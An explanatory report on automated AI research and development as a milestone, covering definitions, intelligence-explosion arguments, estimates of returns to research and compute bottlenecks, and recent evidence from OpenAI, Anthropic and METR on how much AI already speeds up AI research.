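# Automated AI research and development as a milestone in AI progress

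## What is automated AI research, and why do forecasters give it such weight?

Automated AI research and development (automated AI R&D) means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Staff at AI companies already do much of this work with the help of their own models. Many forecasters, and several of the companies, see AI becoming able to do all of it as a milestone unlike any other. Each improvement in AI would then help produce the next, and progress might become much faster. Sceptics think a shortage of computing power or human judgement would hold the process back, and some expect AI to change the world mainly by doing ordinary jobs.

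### What AI researchers do

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published one of the more detailed accounts of the job, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho. It lists more than sixty tasks at leading AI companies, in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

A research team might suspect that a model would learn more if it were trained on the hardest examples last. Someone has to decide whether to give people and chips to that idea rather than to a dozen others. The team then designs a fair test, builds the code and dataset, and runs the training, watching for crashes and keeping a large cluster of chips running. Next, it analyzes whether the gain is real and would hold in a model a hundred times larger, and it reports the result to whoever decides what to try next. These steps describe how people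 work, and Denain and colleagues warn that AI systems may work differently and may not need to write each other memos.

Better AI comes partly from more compute, the computing power that developers use to train models, run them and test ideas. It also comes from methods that get more out of the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures the gains from such methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so halving the compute needed doubles efficiency. On one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

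*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about 4.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency about three times. Together, these increase "effective compute", the product of the two, more than tenfold a year. Automated researchers could start work on algorithmic efficiency straight away, but they couldn't quickly supply the factories and electricity needed for more chips.

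### How much automation counts

People use the phrase "automated AI research" for very different arrangements. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop in July 2025, and the workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research. By that definition, a chatbot that saves a researcher time by explaining an error message qualifies.

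Automated coding is a stronger claim, though coding belongs mostly to the build phase. An agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, may go further by writing the code, running the experiment and analysing the result for a question a person has set. OpenAI's "automated research intern" is one such system. Full automation means AI does the work of all six phases at least as well as people. Superhuman research is a further step, in which AI outdoes the best human scientists.

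Two of these levels have sharper definitions, based on whether a company would choose AI over human staff. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, says an Automated Coder has arrived when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Both definitions depend on the AI's value to the company, which can't be judged by counting the lines of code it writes.

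A laboratory where agents write nearly all the code and people choose the experiments would have automated AI R&D by CSET's definition. If the agents also run and analyse the experiments, they are doing research tasks under human direction. It is less obvious whether the laboratory has an Automated Coder. It may have one if its engineers only skim the agents' work and the company could let them go tomorrow, but not if the engineers rescue one project in three and the company would sooner give up the agents. The share of AI-written code could be the same in both cases. On this evidence the laboratory has no Superhuman AI Researcher, and it clearly lacks full automation, because people still choose the experiments.

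That gap limits how much agents can speed up research. If choosing experiments took a fifth of the total time at the start, and people keep choosing at their old pace, even infinitely fast agents could make the whole cycle at most five times faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at the company, where agents take on more and more of the coding and troubleshooting while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

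Such a laboratory might also keep people in charge after it no longer needed them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish automatability from automation. Research is automatable when AI could make equivalent improvements on its own at equal cost, but regulation or slow adoption could delay its actual automation.

### From Good's argument to company plans

The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

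Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, extended the argument in 2001 and 2008, and Cunningham and colleagues credit him with popularising the name recursive self-improvement (RSI). They also identify a gap in Good's reasoning. A machine may well design a better machine, but progress can still slow if each improvement is harder to find than the last or if some other input runs short.

Forecasters later built the idea into quantitative models, such as Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, and into scenarios with dates attached. AI companies now plan for it, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that in July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI R&D through international coordination.

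The vocabulary remained imprecise as it spread. Cunningham and colleagues complain that authors use RSI "often inconsistently". In the loosest sense, it covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, including the photocopier. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that Xerox's first successful office copier, released in 1959, surely helped Xerox's staff develop the next one, though the effect faded almost at once. Favaro and Clark (2026) reserve RSI for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. Other authors define it by acceleration, with or without full automation. OpenAI uses "RSI", "rapid RSI" and "full RSI" in one document without defining where any of them begins. Someone who says that RSI is under way may therefore mean only that programmers at an AI company use AI.

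### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out an influential version of the case for an intelligence explosion in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He starts from the premise that AI only has to automate AI research, not everything. Researchers do this work on a computer, where they read the literature, think of an idea, test it, interpret the result and repeat. Several of the field's big advances were small changes to code. By simple extrapolation, Aschenbrenner thought AI could match the best human researchers by the end of 2027.

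He then estimated the number of automated researchers. He assumed tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, at about a dollar an hour each. At OpenAI's prices for its GPT-4 Turbo model, a dollar bought roughly 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, so 30 million such chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. His rough guess was that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Dividing the two hourly figures gives about 170 million human-equivalents, which he rounded up to 200 million. He set aside half the chips for experiments, leaving 100 million researchers working day and night, compared with a few hundred people at a leading laboratory.

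Prices are a rough guide to what chips can do, and the speed of human thought in tokens is very uncertain. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, there would still be ten million researchers, so the argument depends little on the exact figure.

Aschenbrenner's claims about speed are shakier. He expected the systems to start at about five times human speed, and proposed running fewer copies faster, with one million of them at 100 times human speed. The rule he borrows for this trade replaces 125 copies with one copy 25 times as fast. At the starting speed, his 100 million human-equivalents would be 20 million copies, which the rule would reduce to about 160,000 fast copies rather than a million. He also expected 100 million researchers at 100 times human speed before long, which requires the automated researchers to find large efficiency gains first. He thought they would, because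 a year after GPT-4's release, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ran about ten times faster than the original GPT-4 with similar scores on reasoning tests.

The last premise concerns how much progress this effort would produce. Algorithmic efficiency was improving by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over ten years. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to achieve that gain in a year or less. He compares it to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate supports the comparison, since they put that jump at 100,000 to a million times in effective training compute.

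The argument requires only that a million times more research effort make progress ten times faster. Its weak point is experiments, because the automated researchers would have no more compute for testing ideas than people had, and might have to wait for results. Aschenbrenner calls this the most important bottleneck. He reports a good objection from his friend James Bradbury, that tens of thousands of academics study machine learning yet contribute little to progress at the leading laboratories, apparently because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner answers that many academics worked on the wrong problems and did not know the laboratories' unpublished methods. He also thinks better intuition and fewer bugs would let automated researchers get at least ten times more from each unit of compute. Colleagues at AI laboratories gave him some support for this, saying that avoiding bugs and choosing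 experiments well could cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten, but the rest is his judgement about automated researchers that do not yet exist.

### Three feedback loops

Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion relies only on software improvements. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill add two slower feedback loops that involve hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss the software loop in their own paper. The table gives rough odds from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that a loop would keep accelerating by itself once AI ran it, ignoring human obstacles such as regulation.

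| Loop | Work that AI must take over | Main delay in each turn | Odds of acceleration | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Training a new model, about three months; fine-tuning takes less | About 50% | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Fitting new technology into factories and printing chips, many months | About 65% | About 6 |
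| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories, from mining onwards | Building new factories, years | About 80% | About 5, using energy captured on Earth |

The software loop is the fastest, since software can be improved in months, but it is also the least likely to sustain itself, because good ideas may run out. Expanding chip production is slow and needs capable robots, but the case for continued growth is simpler, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots. Progress could therefore continue even if the software loop stalled. Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software improves by about three orders of magnitude and then stalls, and the hardware loops slowly take over. The type of loop would also affect who holds power. A software explosion would favour whoever already owned the most chips and the best algorithms, perhaps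 a single American company, while chip production would involve many countries.

MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the argument to the rest of science. They estimate that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year, and that the compute available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends could increase the number of AI workers 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI research effort matched the human total, it would soon far exceed it, and they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They concede that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less.

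### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think forecasters give automated R&D too much weight. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they accept that fully automating R&D would add at least a few percentage points to yearly economic growth, but they deny that it would be the most valuable use of such AI.

They begin with growth accounts, which show that US labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private R&D contributed around 0.2 percentage points of that, and public R&D perhaps as much again, so research explains about a fifth of the growth. Investment in equipment and buildings explains about half. American employers also spend about twenty times more on labour in general than on research labour. They therefore argue that anyone who wants to raise output should automate whatever the economy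 spends most on.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that if research needs experiments as well as ideas, a fixed stock of chips will eventually stop the software loop. In US manufacturing, labour and capital substitute for each other only imperfectly, and a similar limit in AI research would end the acceleration before software became ten times more efficient. They say they know of no good estimate of how strong this limit is in AI research.

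Their remaining argument is that automating research takes more than abstract reasoning, which they judged would suffice for only six of the fourteen tasks in a medical scientist's job. An AI that could do the other eight could also do many ordinary jobs, so they expect visible waves of job automation before any explosion in science. Replying to readers under a forum copy of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Barnett added that the claim is about research as an input. It was not meant to play down new technology, which also depends on infrastructure and ordinary labour.

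The best reply is that AI research is unlike most other research. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists reasons to expect its automation early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them saves money even if the AI is expensive to run. The work faces little regulation. A bad idea leads to a failed experiment, whereas a surgeon's mistake can kill a patient. The companies that build AI know this job best and have records of how people do it. The response also points out that Erdil and Barnett leave out the chip technology loop, and that governments competing for military advantage may care more about AI and weapons research than about total output.

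That reply seriously weakens the argument from skills. Medical scientists handle toxic samples and operate electron microscopes, and AI researchers do neither. OpenAI reports that use of coding agents has grown faster among its researchers than among its other teams, which fits early automation of AI research, though this is one company's account of itself. The growth accounts still hold, but they are about where output comes from. Most of an economy's growth could come from automating ordinary work, even if automated research produced the AI that does that work. Only the argument about experiments gives a reason the software loop could stop, and neither side has the measurement it needs.

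### Why new data may not settle it

Participants in the CSET workshop were similarly divided. Toner and colleagues found that some expected rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability, while others expected slower progress and then a plateau. They attributed much of the disagreement to different assumptions about how automation proceeds. One view is that AI takes over a growing share of the work and the gains compound. A variant has AI taking over the work in the same way, but with improvements too small to keep compounding. Other participants expected a few hard-to-automate tasks to limit the overall pace, or thought that progress would keep creating new kinds of work that only people could do.

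People who expect slow AI progress and people who expect fast progress can both interpret the same evidence to fit their view. If AI models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone who expects slow progress sees a limit on general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress sees clumsy software that engineers will soon fix. If AI then takes over a larger share of research tasks, the person who expects fast progress sees momentum, while the other replies that those tasks were the easiest to specify and check. Participants also disagreed about whether AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at much else without costly new data from other fields.

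They did broadly agree that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for, and that companies should share better evidence. But Toner and colleagues warn that data on setting the direction of research, the hardest part of the job, may be scarce until shortly before full automation.

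## Would AI progress keep speeding up once AI does the research?

Automated researchers would be numerous and cheap, so AI progress would probably jump when they arrived. It would keep accelerating only if their improvements sped up research faster than new ideas became harder to find. Economists express this as a fairly simple mathematical condition. Most of the disagreement is over what number to put into it and whether a shortage of compute would limit the acceleration.

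### Davidson's takeoff model

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, Tom Davidson modelled how automation could lead to further automation. In his "compute-centric" model, what AI can do depends on its effective compute, and as that grows, AI can do a larger share of the economy's cognitive tasks. Davidson measured takeoff from the point where AI could readily do 20% of those tasks, weighted by economic value, to the point where it could do them all.

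Those tasks include AI research. When AI takes over part of it, people can spend their time on the rest. Software and chips then improve faster, so AI can do the next tasks sooner. A gap that would take many years to close at the old pace might close in a few. Davidson estimated a 50% chance that takeoff would last less than three years, and about a 25% chance that it would last less than one.

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), he and Thomas Houlden considered what would happen after AI research was fully automated if the stock of chips stayed fixed. They guessed there was about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes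 the gains from buying more chips.

### When each doubling comes faster

Estimates like these depend heavily on r, the returns to research. Suppose that A = E^r, where A is the efficiency of AI software and E is all the research effort so far. Then each time E doubles, A doubles r times.

To double efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But once AI does the research, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of automated researchers that the same chips can run. With twice the workforce, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

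At r = 1 the two effects cancel, and every doubling takes the same time. At r = 1.5 each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month, the second takes 24 days, and efficiency rises a thousandfold in less than four and a half months. Under the formula, efficiency would become infinite before the end of the fifth month, so in reality r must fall below 1 as software nears its physical limits.

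At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. If the first doubling again takes a month, the first five take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times more efficient in ten months.

Human population growth had an r above 1 for most of history, according to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025). The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it.

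The formula also shows why full automation does not guarantee acceleration. Automation determines the initial size of the workforce, and therefore how long the first doubling takes, but whether the second doubling is faster depends on r. A company could replace its whole research staff with a million AI copies and make very rapid progress at first, only for that progress to slow down.

### Estimating r

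Nobody can observe r in a fully automated laboratory yet, so researchers estimate it from past human research, by counting how many times software efficiency doubled for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Daniel Eth and Davidson collected such estimates, mostly from Epoch AI's work, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The last column of the table shows the results of the formula above.

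| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 0.61 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, and Epoch AI's range for it is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson adjust for gains the figures leave out. Fine-tuning and the tools developers build around a model multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. Counting new abilities, as well as reductions in the computing power needed for existing ones, might double it again. With these adjustments, they reach a range of about 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power grew throughout the period the data covers but would not grow in a pure software explosion.

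Davidson and Houlden settled on 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, and at the top, about 0.6 times as long. Because the range extends well below and well above 1, Forethought's odds of about 50% for the software loop reflect little more than uncertainty.

The adjustments are the weakest part of the estimate, because they are judgement calls and any one of them could move r across the threshold. The underlying measurements also have problems. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers, which misses changes in their quality. The image recognition figure is for the compute needed to train a system, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run one.

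Growing compute may have inflated the estimates in another way, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025, then trains another in 2026 with new algorithms and three times the compute. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the newer model, so the new ones look 3.3 times more efficient. But at the 2025 scale they would be only 2.5 times more efficient, which is the relevant figure if compute stays fixed.

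Davidson thinks the real correction is probably small, because AI companies are likely to measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. But even a modest correction matters when the estimate of r is close to the threshold. Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, lowering the gain from 3.3 to 2.5 cuts r by about a quarter. In his example, an estimate of 1.2 would drop to about 0.9.

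### Whether labour can replace compute

The derivation above assumes that twice as many automated researchers do twice as much research. They may do less than twice as much if they have to wait for experiments, as Aschenbrenner recognised.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows how research output changes if labour grows while experiment compute stays fixed, with the two inputs weighted equally.

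| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (labour replaces compute easily) | 4.3 times | 266 times |
| 1 (output is the square root of labour times compute) | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 (labour replaces compute poorly) | 1.8 times | just under 2 times |

In the square-root case, doubling the workforce multiplies research output by only about 1.4, so r would have to exceed 2 rather than 1 for progress to accelerate. Below an elasticity of 1, output has a ceiling. At 0.5, for example, it can never reach twice its starting level, however many researchers the company adds. Acceleration therefore eventually stops at any r, unless progress in the field would speed up by itself even with a constant human staff, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider fairly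 implausible.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period. If companies respond by shifting heavily towards compute, then compute and researchers are good substitutes. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, comfortably high enough for a software explosion.

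They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of compute got cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

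Averaging the two figures would be a mistake because they rest on different assumptions about what an experiment is, and the data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

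People who expect an explosion have two main replies. The first is that experiments can be small. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson think automated researchers could do more of this, and could also catch bugs before a run and stop it once the answer is clear. The second is that better algorithms make training need less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments every year. If a researcher could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, compute would hardly limit experiments of that size.

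In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning from experiments at a thousandth of full scale lets a company run a thousand times as many, but that is a one-off gain. To keep progress accelerating, automated researchers would have to go on learning from smaller and smaller experiments. Algorithms that reduce the compute needed for training don't straightforwardly help either, because they also improve the company's best model, and an experiment at that model's scale still takes as many chips as before. They help only if researchers can learn what they need from models well behind the frontier. Researchers surely can when fixing a bug or tuning a prompt, but it is much less clear that they can when trying to discover a new way to train the largest models.

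Training time could also slow progress, since a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. For instance, if algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a company could cut the length of its next training run to a third and still use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model.

### Adding up the feedback loops

The analysis so far assumes full automation, but AI already does part of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for accelerating progress that applies at any stage of automation. In their basic model, better algorithms affect further progress by two routes. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps it find improvements. The strength of each route is the product of the elasticities along it,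 where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if the two strengths add up to more than one.

In the earlier derivation, which is a special case, the growing difficulty of finding ideas contributes 1 − 1/r and the growing automated workforce contributes 1. The sum is 2 − 1/r, which exceeds one exactly when r does. A shortage of compute, data or human judgement reduces the workforce's contribution, so a sum that starts above one may not stay there.

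Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate when the condition holds, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes the return to research 1. From the past relationship between compute and the index, they calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if one more index point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to meet the condition.

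The actual gain seems to be lower. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, though they expect the gain from each point to grow as models improve.

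I don't think we can conclude much from the comparison, because it depends so strongly on the speed of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when all stages of development are counted. Using that estimate and changing nothing else roughly doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculate.

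Even a real acceleration might be narrow. The feedback loop requires AI that is good at improving algorithms, but that AI may not be as good at running a business or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which feed back into research, from broad ones, which affect the economy. AI might improve quickly at algorithms and mathematics because a computer can check the results, and slowly at messier work because there is less data. Progress could also come in spurts. If half of a training run's cost comes from a process that AI can't improve, then eliminating the other half only doubles overall efficiency.

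In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) questions an assumption behind most estimates of r, that enough weak researchers can equal a strong one. Taken literally, this implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead treats research as many tasks that depend on each other. AI has to become able to do more of these tasks, and each chip has to get more work done. Without the efficiency gains, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread over a growing range of tasks, and if AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people slow down the whole process.

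Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates that r is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. He bases the capability estimate partly on how long a task AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

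In this model, people always keep some share of the tasks, so an explosion can happen without full automation if that share shrinks fast enough. But the model includes only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute for experiments, so the 49% is closer to the odds of an explosion if experiments never delay research.

### Compute in the latest models

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

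Three older models show how this can happen. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training. Yet Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The improvement came largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success.

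This is good evidence that better algorithms can help even when training runs don't keep growing fast. It is much weaker evidence about whether research needs a lot of compute for experiments, because a company can keep its final training runs modest and still use a great many chips to work out what should go into them. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

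The same problem affects signs that progress is already accelerating. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, although progress on measures of what the models can do has not sped up to match. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at AI's contribution more directly. But AI companies have been adding chips all the while, so faster progress does not show that software would keep accelerating without more chips.

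## How much of AI research do AI systems do now?

AI systems now do much of the coding, debugging and monitoring in AI research at the leading companies, while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. It is much harder to tell how much this speeds up research. Usage figures measure only how much the agents do, and the best estimate of their effect on progress depends largely on evidence that Anthropic has redacted. In public tests, agents have so far done poorly at producing new research on their own.

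### OpenAI's research intern

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two deadlines in October 2025: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline. An intern-level assistant is well short of full automation, since OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

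Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and one in ten used more than $7,000.

Agent-workdays measure running time, though, so a researcher who leaves four agents running for eight hours adds four agent-workdays to the total, even if she throws away everything they produce. As eWeek points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

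OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into the six phases of research that Denain and colleagues describe. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. It had grown by August, and so had technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning still made up a minimal share. But OpenAI counted tokens, and choosing an experiment takes fewer tokens than programming one, so planning would look small even if agents did a fair amount of it.

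An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But someone had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well be messier.

More convincing evidence that agents help comes from the office hours that several OpenAI teams held for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Experiments per researcher also rose, reaching a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had grown a lot too, so agents don't account for the whole increase. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these figures.

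### Why self-reports and code counts mislead

Asking people how much faster they work with AI is easy, but they can be wrong even about whether it speeds them up or slows them down. Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which it randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on tasks that experienced open-source developers were doing. The developers took about 20% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown result is out of date.

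*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with a larger trial that METR began in August 2025. Many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If those developers were the ones who gained most from AI, the trial would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers the new data very weak evidence of how much more.

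Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but reintroduce the first problem. METR (2026) calls them "flawed but useful", the main flaw being that respondents struggle with complex quantitative questions. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to the company's staff survey, citing its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

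Code output seems to be a relatively objective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated what this might mean for research, though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree with the analysis. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI speeds up only coding, then in a standard economic model their total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

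That result barely depends on how well code can substitute for other research work, staying between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a plausible range. If code is a poor substitute, researchers who still produce eight times as much of it must be coding extremely fast, which frees time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, they have moved most of their time into coding, so their output per hour of coding has risen less.

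The estimate is much more sensitive to the code's value. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI-written code may also be longer. Developers in METR's 2025 trial added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for a value in the middle of that range lowers Kwa's range to about 1.8 to 2.1. Some AI-written code, such as a web page for watching one's own agents, would not have been worth writing by hand. Kwa settles on about 2.5, partly because Anthropic's output rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times, even though AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that rise.

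A reader who replied to Kwa described the remaining problem. Their team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. The quality of AI-written code also matters. METR's *Notes* include a study in which software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Anthropic counts only merged code, which should exclude the worst of these changes, but merged code can still be useless for research.

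Even an accurate estimate of how much more productive AI makes researchers would overstate its effect on progress, because research also needs compute. In April 2026 Anthropic said its overall speed-up from AI was "well short of" a doubling. Kwa sees no contradiction between that and a larger gain in researcher productivity. One rule of thumb, from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for AI research as a whole to go twice as fast.

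### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment instead measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

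The public part of the analysis uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they had risen since. The comparison included unreleased models, each dated from when most employees could use it.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
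| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes mainly from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. On the benchmark data alone, the speed-up could be anywhere from slight to nearly threefold. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

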